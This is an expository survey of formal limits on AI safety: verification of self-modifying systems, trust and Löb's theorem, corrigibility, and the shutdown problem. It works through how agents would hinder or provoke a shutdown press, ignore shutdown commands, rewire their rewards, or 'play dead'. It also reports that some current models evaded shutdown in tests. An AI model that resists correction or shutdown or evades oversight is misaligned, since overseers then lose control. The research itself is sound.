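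Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about *finite structures*, which are finite sets of objects with stated relations between them. One example is the record of a finished computation, whose objects are time steps and memory cells. Anyone can check whether a sentence of ordinary logic holds in one finite structure by going through its objects. But Trakhtenbrot proved that the sentences that hold in every finite structure do not form a confirmable set.

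To see why, take any machine and write a sentence that describes a complete run, in which the machine starts in its first state, each step follows from the one before, and the machine eventually stops. If the machine stops, the record of its run is a finite structure that fits the sentence. If it runs forever, no finite structure fits. The sentence's negation therefore holds in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every machine that runs forever. Failures can still be confirmed, as with safety above, because a search through larger and larger structures eventually finds any counterexample.

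Developers rarely need a guarantee this broad, because "every finite structure" includes computers with more memory than anyone could build. Once a developer sets a maximum size, only finitely many cases remain and the question becomes decidable. The theorem also does not rule out proofs that a particular property holds at every size. For example, programmers can prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

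Gumbau Mezquita's better objection is about the time needed to check even one structure. He argues that if P ≠ PSPACE, a widely believed conjecture, no method is fast in the worst case. He also claims that the time must then grow exponentially, but the conjecture implies only that it outgrows every fixed power of the problem's size.

His second argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves, with a fixed update rule that turns each version's code into the next version's. He proves that for some update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. From this he infers that no algorithm can determine in general whether a program known to be safe will stay safe.

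His own example shows why the inference doesn't follow. A "safe" program there is one that answers every input, and the update produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0, so the new version is never safe. If a checker is told that the present version is safe, it can therefore always predict correctly that the next one won't be. The question was undecidable only because the checker wasn't told whether the present version was safe.

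A different update rule does support his conclusion. Suppose each safe version answers every input with 0 or 1, and the next version searches the old version's answers for a 1 before it answers anything. The next version is safe only if the old version answers 1 to some input. Pérez-Acle's example of programs that always finish shows that no algorithm can determine this in every case. So no checker can predict the effect of every update on every safe program.

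But developers can decide which updates to allow. Gumbau Mezquita notes that they can either permit only a fixed set of changes or stop after each change and check the new version before it acts. He considers the waiting time a drawback, although the old version could often keep working during the check.

Conservative certification also works for updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a gate that accepts only changes small enough to be provably safe. For example, suppose a vehicle's controller keeps it at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and a change of size d in the controller's settings moves the vehicle's path by at most 4d metres. Any change smaller than 0.5 then moves the path by less than 2 metres, so the vehicle can't hit an obstacle. The gate accepts these changes and rejects all others, including many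 that would have done no harm.

On GPT-2, a small language model, the gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that the model reacts to changes no more strongly than estimated. Otherwise the guarantee is void. Scrivens had a proven bound only for updates to at most 17,408 numbers, while the GPT-2 test involved 147,456. The acceptance rate is also weak evidence of how much a system can improve, since every accepted change has to be small.

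Another approach is to recheck the same list of properties at each release. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose developers did this over two series of six releases. An automated checker exhaustively verified, on a simplified model of limited size, that no action could bypass the safety controls. The developers also gave the checker deliberately broken models to make sure that the check could fail. The result applies to the real system only as far as that system behaves like the model.

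Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He argues partly that any verifier that finishes can check only finitely many inputs and may miss a violation elsewhere. That is true of testing, but a verifier that analyses the code can sometimes cover all inputs at once, for example by showing that a program ignores its input and always prints 0.

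The design by Melo and colleagues is a counterexample to the conclusion itself. If updates cannot change the judge or the stock reply, the network behind them can keep changing indefinitely without the system releasing any output the judge disapproves of. The certificate holds as long as the system cannot alter the judge or find a way around it.

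## Limits from self-reference on obedience and trust

The program that defeats a halting checker runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The same trick gives a weak result about obedience, when a machine takes orders about its own obedience, and a much stronger result about trust, when a reasoner has to judge its own proofs.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that people cannot have both complete control and safety under any of his four kinds of control. His proof about explicit control, where the AI carries out the literal command, uses a single order: "Disobey!" Written out, the argument has four premises:

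1. An AI is under explicit control only if it obeys every order.
2. "Disobey!" is an order, and it refers to itself.
3. To obey this order, the AI would have to disobey it.
4. No response can both obey and disobey the same order.

So there is an order that no AI can obey, and no AI is under explicit control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is doubtful. An ordinary order divides the possible responses into those that comply and those that don't. For "Disobey this order", the responses that comply would have to be exactly the ones that don't. No set of responses fits that description, so the sentence specifies nothing to do, although it has the grammar of an order.

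Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two do differ, but this weakens his argument, because an AI that ignores "Disobey!" has withheld nothing the speaker asked for, whereas one that draws no such triangle has clearly failed to do something. He also offers a longer version, "disobey my orders". If that refers only to later orders, the paradox disappears and the AI has conflicting orders, which any chain of command has to deal with.

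In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy object that the same proof covers any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even an agent's control over itself. A sergeant can shout "Disobey!" at a soldier, and a person can resolve to break that same resolution. By the standard of the first premise, no army controls its soldiers and nobody has self-control. They conclude that explicit control needs a better definition, which should at least settle whether agents can control themselves.

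The argument also does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. A tic-tac-toe program that accepted typed commands would fail the test too, although Yampolskiy considers such programs fully controllable. The argument shows only that no agent can obey every sentence that looks like an order. Operators would lose nothing if an AI rejected any order that tells it to disobey that same order. The proof gives no reason to think that advanced AI is harder to control than a person, so that conclusion needs other support.

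### The wider case against control

Most of *On Controllability of AI* consists of informal arguments. One argument against delegated control concerns Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would no longer be us, so the AI would be serving somebody else. This worry is reasonable for very large changes but doesn't apply to small ones. A patient who hasn't seen her test results usually wants her doctor to act on what she would choose if she had seen them.

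Yampolskiy considers deliberate misuse particularly hard to overcome. He argues that if an AI resists control by malicious people, everyone else loses control of it too, and if it doesn't, malicious people can use it to do harm. But passwords already let some people control a computer while keeping others out. A malicious person may still have the password, which is a serious problem but doesn't prove that control is impossible.

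He also quotes a supposed theorem about "global" control. Somebody could take an AI that is provably safe, remove its safeguards and distribute copies that nobody can recall. That is a good reason to worry about who can copy and modify a system, but it does not show that the original was uncontrollable.

Finally, he argues that controlling AI would require solving problems that other fields have proved unsolvable. This argument would hold if control required solving the fully general version of each problem. But control doesn't require a general solution to verification, because a gatekeeper can refuse programs that it cannot check.

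Yampolskiy himself quotes a demanding standard from Yudkowsky for proving that stable goals are impossible, and the order to disobey does not meet it. The proof would have to show either that an AI cannot modify or copy itself many times while keeping its decision-making knowably stable, with a low total risk of failure, or that nobody can knowably tie its decisions to the outcomes its programmers chose.

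### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

A more rigorous result comes from Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which appeared in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. They define three properties of an AI system that can either answer a question or abstain:

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trusts* it if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
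- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some non-zero chance of solving that problem too.

They prove that no system has all three properties. In their main example, the system must determine whether a program finishes on every input. For any system A that uses no randomness and always finishes, one can write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A outputs "always finishes" and stops at once otherwise.

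| A's answer about G | What G does | Is A's answer wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Always finishes" | Runs forever | Yes |
| "Doesn't always finish" | Stops | Yes |
| "Don't know" | Stops | No |

An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G then finishes. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that G always finishes, but if A gave that answer, it would be false. Pérez-Acle's programs for defeating safety certifiers work the same way, since each is safe only because its certifier never approves it.

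Panigrahy and Sharan cover systems that use randomness or may run forever by having the program check a written record of A's computation instead of running A. In one step of the proof, they state that A can never answer "well-behaved" about this program, without assuming that A is accurate. This is slightly too strong, because an inaccurate A could give that answer, and the program would then call itself forever without producing the contradictory output the proof needs. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes accuracy.

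The result extends to planning, searching a network for a route, and checking whether a program enters a harmful state. In a version with a time limit of T steps, A must abstain on some question unless it runs for nearly T steps. People who trust A can answer that question with a proof whose length does not depend on T.

Panigrahy and Sharan regard the definition of trust as the key to the proof. A person who doesn't trust A can still prove that *if* A is accurate, then G always finishes. A system that can write proofs could also prove this about itself. Only someone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that G always finishes, and A cannot give that conclusion as its answer about G without being wrong.

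So the person can solve the problem because they have an extra premise, and they need not be more intelligent than A. A second AI that trusted A could solve it too. The roles can also be reversed. If a computer trusts Alice never to assert anything false, it can evaluate the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence". Alice cannot assert it without making it false, so the computer can conclude that it is true.

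The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans can see mathematical truths that no machine can. Critics of this much-disputed argument reply that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem avoids this objection because they do not claim that human reasoning is superior and assume only that somebody trusts the machine.

The definition of human-level reasoning makes the conclusion sound broader than it is. A system that settled every famous open problem in mathematics but answered "don't know" about G would not count as human-level. If the definition required only solving nearly all the problems people care about, the theorem would not rule out such a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that correcting A's answer about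 G doesn't remove the limit, as with a halting checker.

### Trust that falls short of certainty

The theorem doesn't apply if people trust the system only to some degree. Someone who is 99% sure that A is accurate can be at least 99% sure that G finishes. But she doesn't have a provably correct solution, so A can abstain on G and still count as a human-level reasoner.

Panigrahy and Sharan relax accuracy instead. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They prove that for every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. The program has to consult the system repeatedly to find out how often it gives a certain answer. This version weakens what users trust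 the system to do, but they must trust it just as firmly, since they still have to assume outright that it is calibrated.

A related result explains why an accurate system might need to abstain. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) consider a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each with its own dosage rate, in the shortest time. Using only the faster treatment is best, and if the rates are equal, any split works. The problem is easy to solve when the rates are written as ordinary fractions.

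Suppose an AI must recommend the faster of two treatments, and the question describes one treatment's rate by a program that computes its digits. The program could run the AI on the same question, output digits that match the other treatment's rate until the AI recommends one of the two, and then make the one it didn't recommend slightly faster. An AI that always answers would therefore be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any AI that accepts every such description and always answers will make infinitely many errors, even on a collection of problems that a specialised AI always gets right when each problem has only one wording. No randomised checker can detect these errors with a probability above one half on every input. They also show that an AI can avoid the errors by sometimes saying "I don't know", and that with enough time it can still solve every problem in the collection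 that has a single solution.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

People may trust a system because they have proved it accurate. But if the system could follow the same proof and act on it, it would answer the question about G and be wrong. Logicians found this limit on self-trust much earlier, in formal proof systems.

Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The notation T ⊢ X means that T proves X. Arithmetic can describe proofs by numbering them, so T contains a sentence □X that means "T proves X". The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) means that T is consistent, so it never proves a contradiction.

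Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).

Martin Löb's theorem is about a more modest form of self-trust, the claim that if T proves one particular sentence X, then X is true. In the notation here, the statement in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reads:

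If T ⊢ □X → X, then T ⊢ X.

By Löb's theorem, for any sentence X, T proves □X → X only if it also proves X, even though T is supposed to prove only truths.

The proof relies on three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. T proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then so is Y. T also proves that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable (□X → □□X). In addition to these conditions, the proof needs a self-referential sentence L that T proves is equivalent to □L → X.

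1. Suppose T ⊢ □X → X.
2. From the definition of L and the first two conditions, T proves □L → (□□L → □X).
3. By the third condition, T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □X.
4. Combining this with the supposition, T proves □L → X.
5. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. From □L and □L → X, T proves X.

Gödel's theorem follows when X is the false sentence 0 = 1. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and would therefore have to prove 0 = 1.

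### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an AI trying to build a better version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which may then build others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action only if the formal theory T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same rule and the same T.

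1. The agent knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor takes action b, then □Safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, it has to prove that if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).
3. It therefore needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T also proves Safe(b).

So to approve the successor's future actions by this route, the agent must itself prove that each one is safe. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent can't.

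The difficulty arises even for obviously dangerous actions. To show from the rule alone that its successor will never poison a reservoir, the agent must prove that T never proves that poisoning it is safe. But an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that there is a sentence T can't prove would prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

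An agent can approve a successor that uses a proof system T if the agent's own system is stronger than T and includes the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But then each successor has to reason with a weaker system than its builder, and eventually the system is too weak to be useful.

Another possible fix is to let an agent act on a proof that a proof of safety exists. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a case where this doesn't help. Suppose an agent has proved that either a bridge is safe or T proves that the bridge is safe. It seems that the agent should cross, since either would permit it. But the agent cannot straightforwardly derive either statement on its own, so it still lacks the proof its rule requires. Adding a term for "true" doesn't solve the problem either. If the term applies to the whole enlarged system,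 the system becomes inconsistent. Otherwise, the agent can vouch only for reasoning in the original system.

Logicians can also weaken the Löb conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

The obstacle disappears if the agent doesn't have to rely on its successor's proofs. A fixed filter that allows only actions the agent has already proved safe would be enough, provided that the successor cannot bypass it. Melo and colleagues place a similar filter, which they call a judge, in front of a changing network.

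According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent that proves something about its surroundings must assume prior probabilities for what it will observe, and must also assume that its memory is reliable. Its proofs are therefore no more dependable than statistical estimates built on the same assumptions.

### Replacing proof with probability

The main reply to Löb's theorem is to stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A reasoner can believe that claims it later assigns a 90% probability are true about 90% of the time, without being forced to accept any particular claim.

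*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The paper compares it to a stock market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. For example, a share in "the trillionth digit of this number is 7" might cost 10 cents until somebody computes the digit. The algorithm sets prices so that no trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only limited losses, provided the strategy's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

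This requirement also handles statements about the algorithm's own beliefs, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if the price were clearly above, they would profit by selling. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that traders, who can't read it exactly, can't exploit the difference.

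The same imprecision lets the algorithm trust its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes how the algorithm defers to these beliefs, which draw on more deductions and computing time, as long as it refers to them with limited precision.

The guarantee rules out unlimited profits but allows limited ones, so the algorithm may make any finite number of mistakes, with no fixed date by which they must stop. A developer who has to approve a dangerous successor this year may not be able to wait for the mistakes to stop. The algorithm also trusts its own later beliefs, but a successor might have a different design. Even an agent that trusts a successor's beliefs might not approve of its actions.

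Demski and colleagues address decisions directly, but their results are only mathematical sketches. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. If a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose a policy that behaves the same way without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out every future response in one calculation.

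In another version, the agent chooses one response at a time, but this requires assuming that the agent coordinates well with itself, which it may not. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between, and earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

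Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change itself, which could also be true of an agent with harmful goals.

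## Why a goal-seeking agent may resist or seek its own shutdown

An agent that sees no reason to change its own goals usually has a reason to stop people from changing them, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if it keeps pursuing them. The same goes for shutdown. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody turns it off first, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own survival.

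Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any agents it builds are corrigible too. They then study a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and list five requirements for its utility function:

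1. The agent has a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

They found no utility function that meets all five. A simple design shows why the second and third are hard to meet together. The agent receives its normal task score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can change that probability, but doing so reduces the task's value to 9 points.

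| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Hinders the programmers | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provokes them into pressing | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent does best by hindering the programmers if c is below 7.75, and by provoking them if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that both results hold for any action that changes the chance of the programmers pressing the shutdown button but sets back the task.

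An agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button may do deliberate damage so that the programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes building agents with this goal, because an agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of harming people. The paper acknowledges that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this danger is not so serious.

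A payoff of exactly 10, the most the task can yield, works in the example because the agent gains nothing by making either outcome more likely. This approach, known as *utility indifference*, works only if interfering with the button brings no benefit of its own. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent might find another use for the button's hardware. If dismantling the button made the task worth 11 points instead of 9, hindering the programmers would give the agent an expected 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.9 points, compared with 10 for leaving the button alone.

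Penalties for bad behaviour are no more reliable. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers, penalising deception would lead it to look for ways to mislead them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead consider a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. If she switches it off, that is evidence that its plan was bad for her.

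The robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that being off is worth 0. If she always makes the right decision, the expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
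- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore defers, and gains 4 by doing so. In general, let U be the action's value to the human and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The advantage of deferring is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

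Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. Acting at once is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4. The threshold is 0.4 because a robot that acts at once is also wrong with probability 0.4. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is.

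A more confident robot therefore defers only to a more reliable human. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it defers only if she errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

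*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot serving an imperfect human will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Systems that produce only a single best estimate of her preferences, as standard neural networks do, fail this condition.

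Private information makes the robot's incentives harder to predict. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either the human or the robot more information can make the robot defer more or less often, even when both act optimally for the human. Designers therefore can't assume a better-informed overseer will get more chances to intervene.

### When the robot's model of the human is wrong

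Whether the robot defers depends on its beliefs, which may be false. Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, but the designers mistakenly gave the robot a prior probability of 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring.

Carey constructs cases where the mistake is in the reward function instead. The robot knows its reward function except for one number, θ, which only the human knows. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it. When θ = 1, she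 loses 50 points. That happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the robot could ever gain for her.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. The robot expects the human to give good instructions, apart from random mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases. Under its faulty reward function, shutting down is never the best action, so it can only interpret a shutdown command as one of these mistakes and ignores it.

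Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown commands works better. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her an average of 0.9 points. But the faulty robot will avoid situations in which the command works if it can, and the average then becomes negative again.

Carey argues that a shutdown button is needed exactly when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the robot having the right prior and reward function. He prefers to rely on a small verified module, although his own example shows that the rest of the system may still bypass it.

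### Thornley's theorems

The conflict between the second and third requirements does not depend on numerical payoffs. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. His first theorem needs six assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Menu-independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available |
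| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Monotonicity | A higher chance of the better of two prospects is better |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference |
| Backward induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present options accordingly |
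| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares about what happens afterwards, not about whether it tried to interfere with the button |

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one.

For example, suppose the agent can set the chance of a press to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, as in the table with the payoff c. The agent uses backward induction to work out what to expect if the button is unpressed (A) or pressed (B). Under the last assumption, interfering with the button doesn't change how good A or B is, so the agent is choosing only between a 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 chance of A. If it prefers A to B, monotonicity implies that 0.9 is best, so it hinders the press.

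The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between A and B. But according to Benavoli and colleagues' summary, Thornley also proves that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one to the other. An abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button.

### Nayebi's proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims a broader impossibility. He considers agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Their environments have finitely many states, which the agent can observe only partly, and three special features:

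- An action OFF shuts the agent down, and its reward is zero from then on.
- An action REWIRE permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

According to the proposition, no single reward stream can satisfy all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. The proof shows that the agent won't choose OFF if it expects a positive total reward from continuing, and that it will choose REWIRE whenever it can, because nothing else gives as much reward. It also shows that if a valuable resource can be reached only through a catastrophic state, the agent will go through that state.

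Much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. Setting the reward after shutdown to zero excludes the compensating payoff of 10 that worked in the earlier example. The proof also counts the REWIRE step itself at the new, higher rate, so designers can't deter the agent by penalising it. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent cares about the reward signal it will receive after the change. The agents that Soares and colleagues describe judge the future by their present goals, so they would gain nothing from REWIRE unless it served those goals.

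### Ranking the objectives

Nayebi's solution is to score the agent separately on five objectives. In order of priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He then adds the scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a higher objective.

For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible effect is penalised by a full point. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy his conditions. The first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so with a weight of 7, waiting gains 14 points over acting. The other four objectives together can favour acting by at most 13, so the agent always waits. This total is also a single number, so the earlier impossibility must come from the rewards the proposition assumes,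 not from combining everything into one score.

The obvious drawback is that the agent never acts without approval when it could ask for it. Its obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result, because a careless overseer may approve something harmful. Using a theorem from *Human Control* (2023), Nayebi proves that people don't lose on average if shutting down is harmless on average and the overseer always stops the agent when continuing would be worse.

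The guarantee also weakens over many rounds. Let γ be the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each round of delay. If γ is at least 1/2, later rounds can together matter as much as the present one, and designers have to limit the size of the rewards as well as raise the first weight. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure multiplies the agent's estimation and planning errors by a factor that depends on the number of rounds. For γ = 0.4, this factor grows from 1 for a single round to more than 6,000 for ten.

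Benavoli and colleagues go further and give the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The robot must value being off above everything else only after a human has told it to shut down, because if it always did, it would shut down without being asked. They acknowledge that this dependence on the instruction is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

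Strict priority can also make a robot useless when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that staying idle reduces the chance of missing a shutdown command from one in a million to one in a billion. If the robot's highest priority is never to miss such a command, it has to stay idle, however valuable its work is.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's POST proposal is to give agents preferences only between courses of events of equal length. A POST agent prefers ten coins to five if it will run for an hour in both cases, but has no preference between getting five coins in a one-hour run and ten coins in a two-hour run.

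Offering the agent an eleventh coin for the two-hour run wouldn't change that. But an indifferent agent would choose the longer run as soon as it offered slightly more, which is how reusing the button's hardware made utility indifference fail.

Having no preference does not determine what the agent will do. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained agents to choose each available length with equal probability and to collect as many coins as possible within each. In simple grid worlds, the agents scored close to perfect on both measures.

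In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this approach sacrifices a lot of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins. The agent trained to randomise presses it only half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares each result only with the best possible result for the same number of steps. A POST robot would likewise have no preference between recharging its battery and letting it run out.

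The human in the off-switch game may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that there are options she can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is forced to choose between such options, she will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. The robot then overestimates how often she makes mistakes and has less reason to defer to her.

### Do the theorems show that shutdown will be difficult?

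Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but doubts that it supports the usual argument for existential risk. That argument assumes that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would lead to a catastrophe, but the agent in Thornley's proof has not received any request. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to.

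A shutdown request could change an agent's behaviour in two ways. First, the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between complying with the request and evading it, so it would violate Thornley's last assumption.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about agents in situations they never met in training. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in such a situation, swapping the rewards of two states produces one that makes a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, the agent is therefore at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new situations, so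 a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, give conditions under which good shutdown behaviour does carry over to similar settings. If every nearly optimal policy shuts down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting every policy close enough to optimal shuts down within N + 1. The exception is an agent that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the setting, yet the agent may then never shut down.

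The best reply to Thorstad comes from Carey's cases. A shutdown request changes an agent's mind only if the agent already has roughly the right idea of what the request is evidence for. The robot with the sign error considered the command and dismissed it as a mistake. Thorstad anticipates that critics might assume agents are badly confused about human preferences, or unconcerned with them, and asks them to defend that assumption, but Carey's example needs only one wrong sign. The example shows that a request does not guarantee shutdown. It does not show how often developers will make such errors or fail to notice them, so Thorstad is right that the theorems alone do not establish how difficult shutdown will be. In tests, some current models have evaded shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions usually reduced or eliminated this.

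## How much information control and agreement require

Operators can lose control even of a system that never resists them if they can't tell what it is doing or have too few ways to respond. Control theory quantifies both limits, and a recent theorem quantifies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on a goal.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), presented his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He started from a game with two players. The first player picks a disturbance. The second sees it and picks a response, hoping for a particular outcome. Both players can see a table that lists the outcome of each pair of moves.

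Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Response B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

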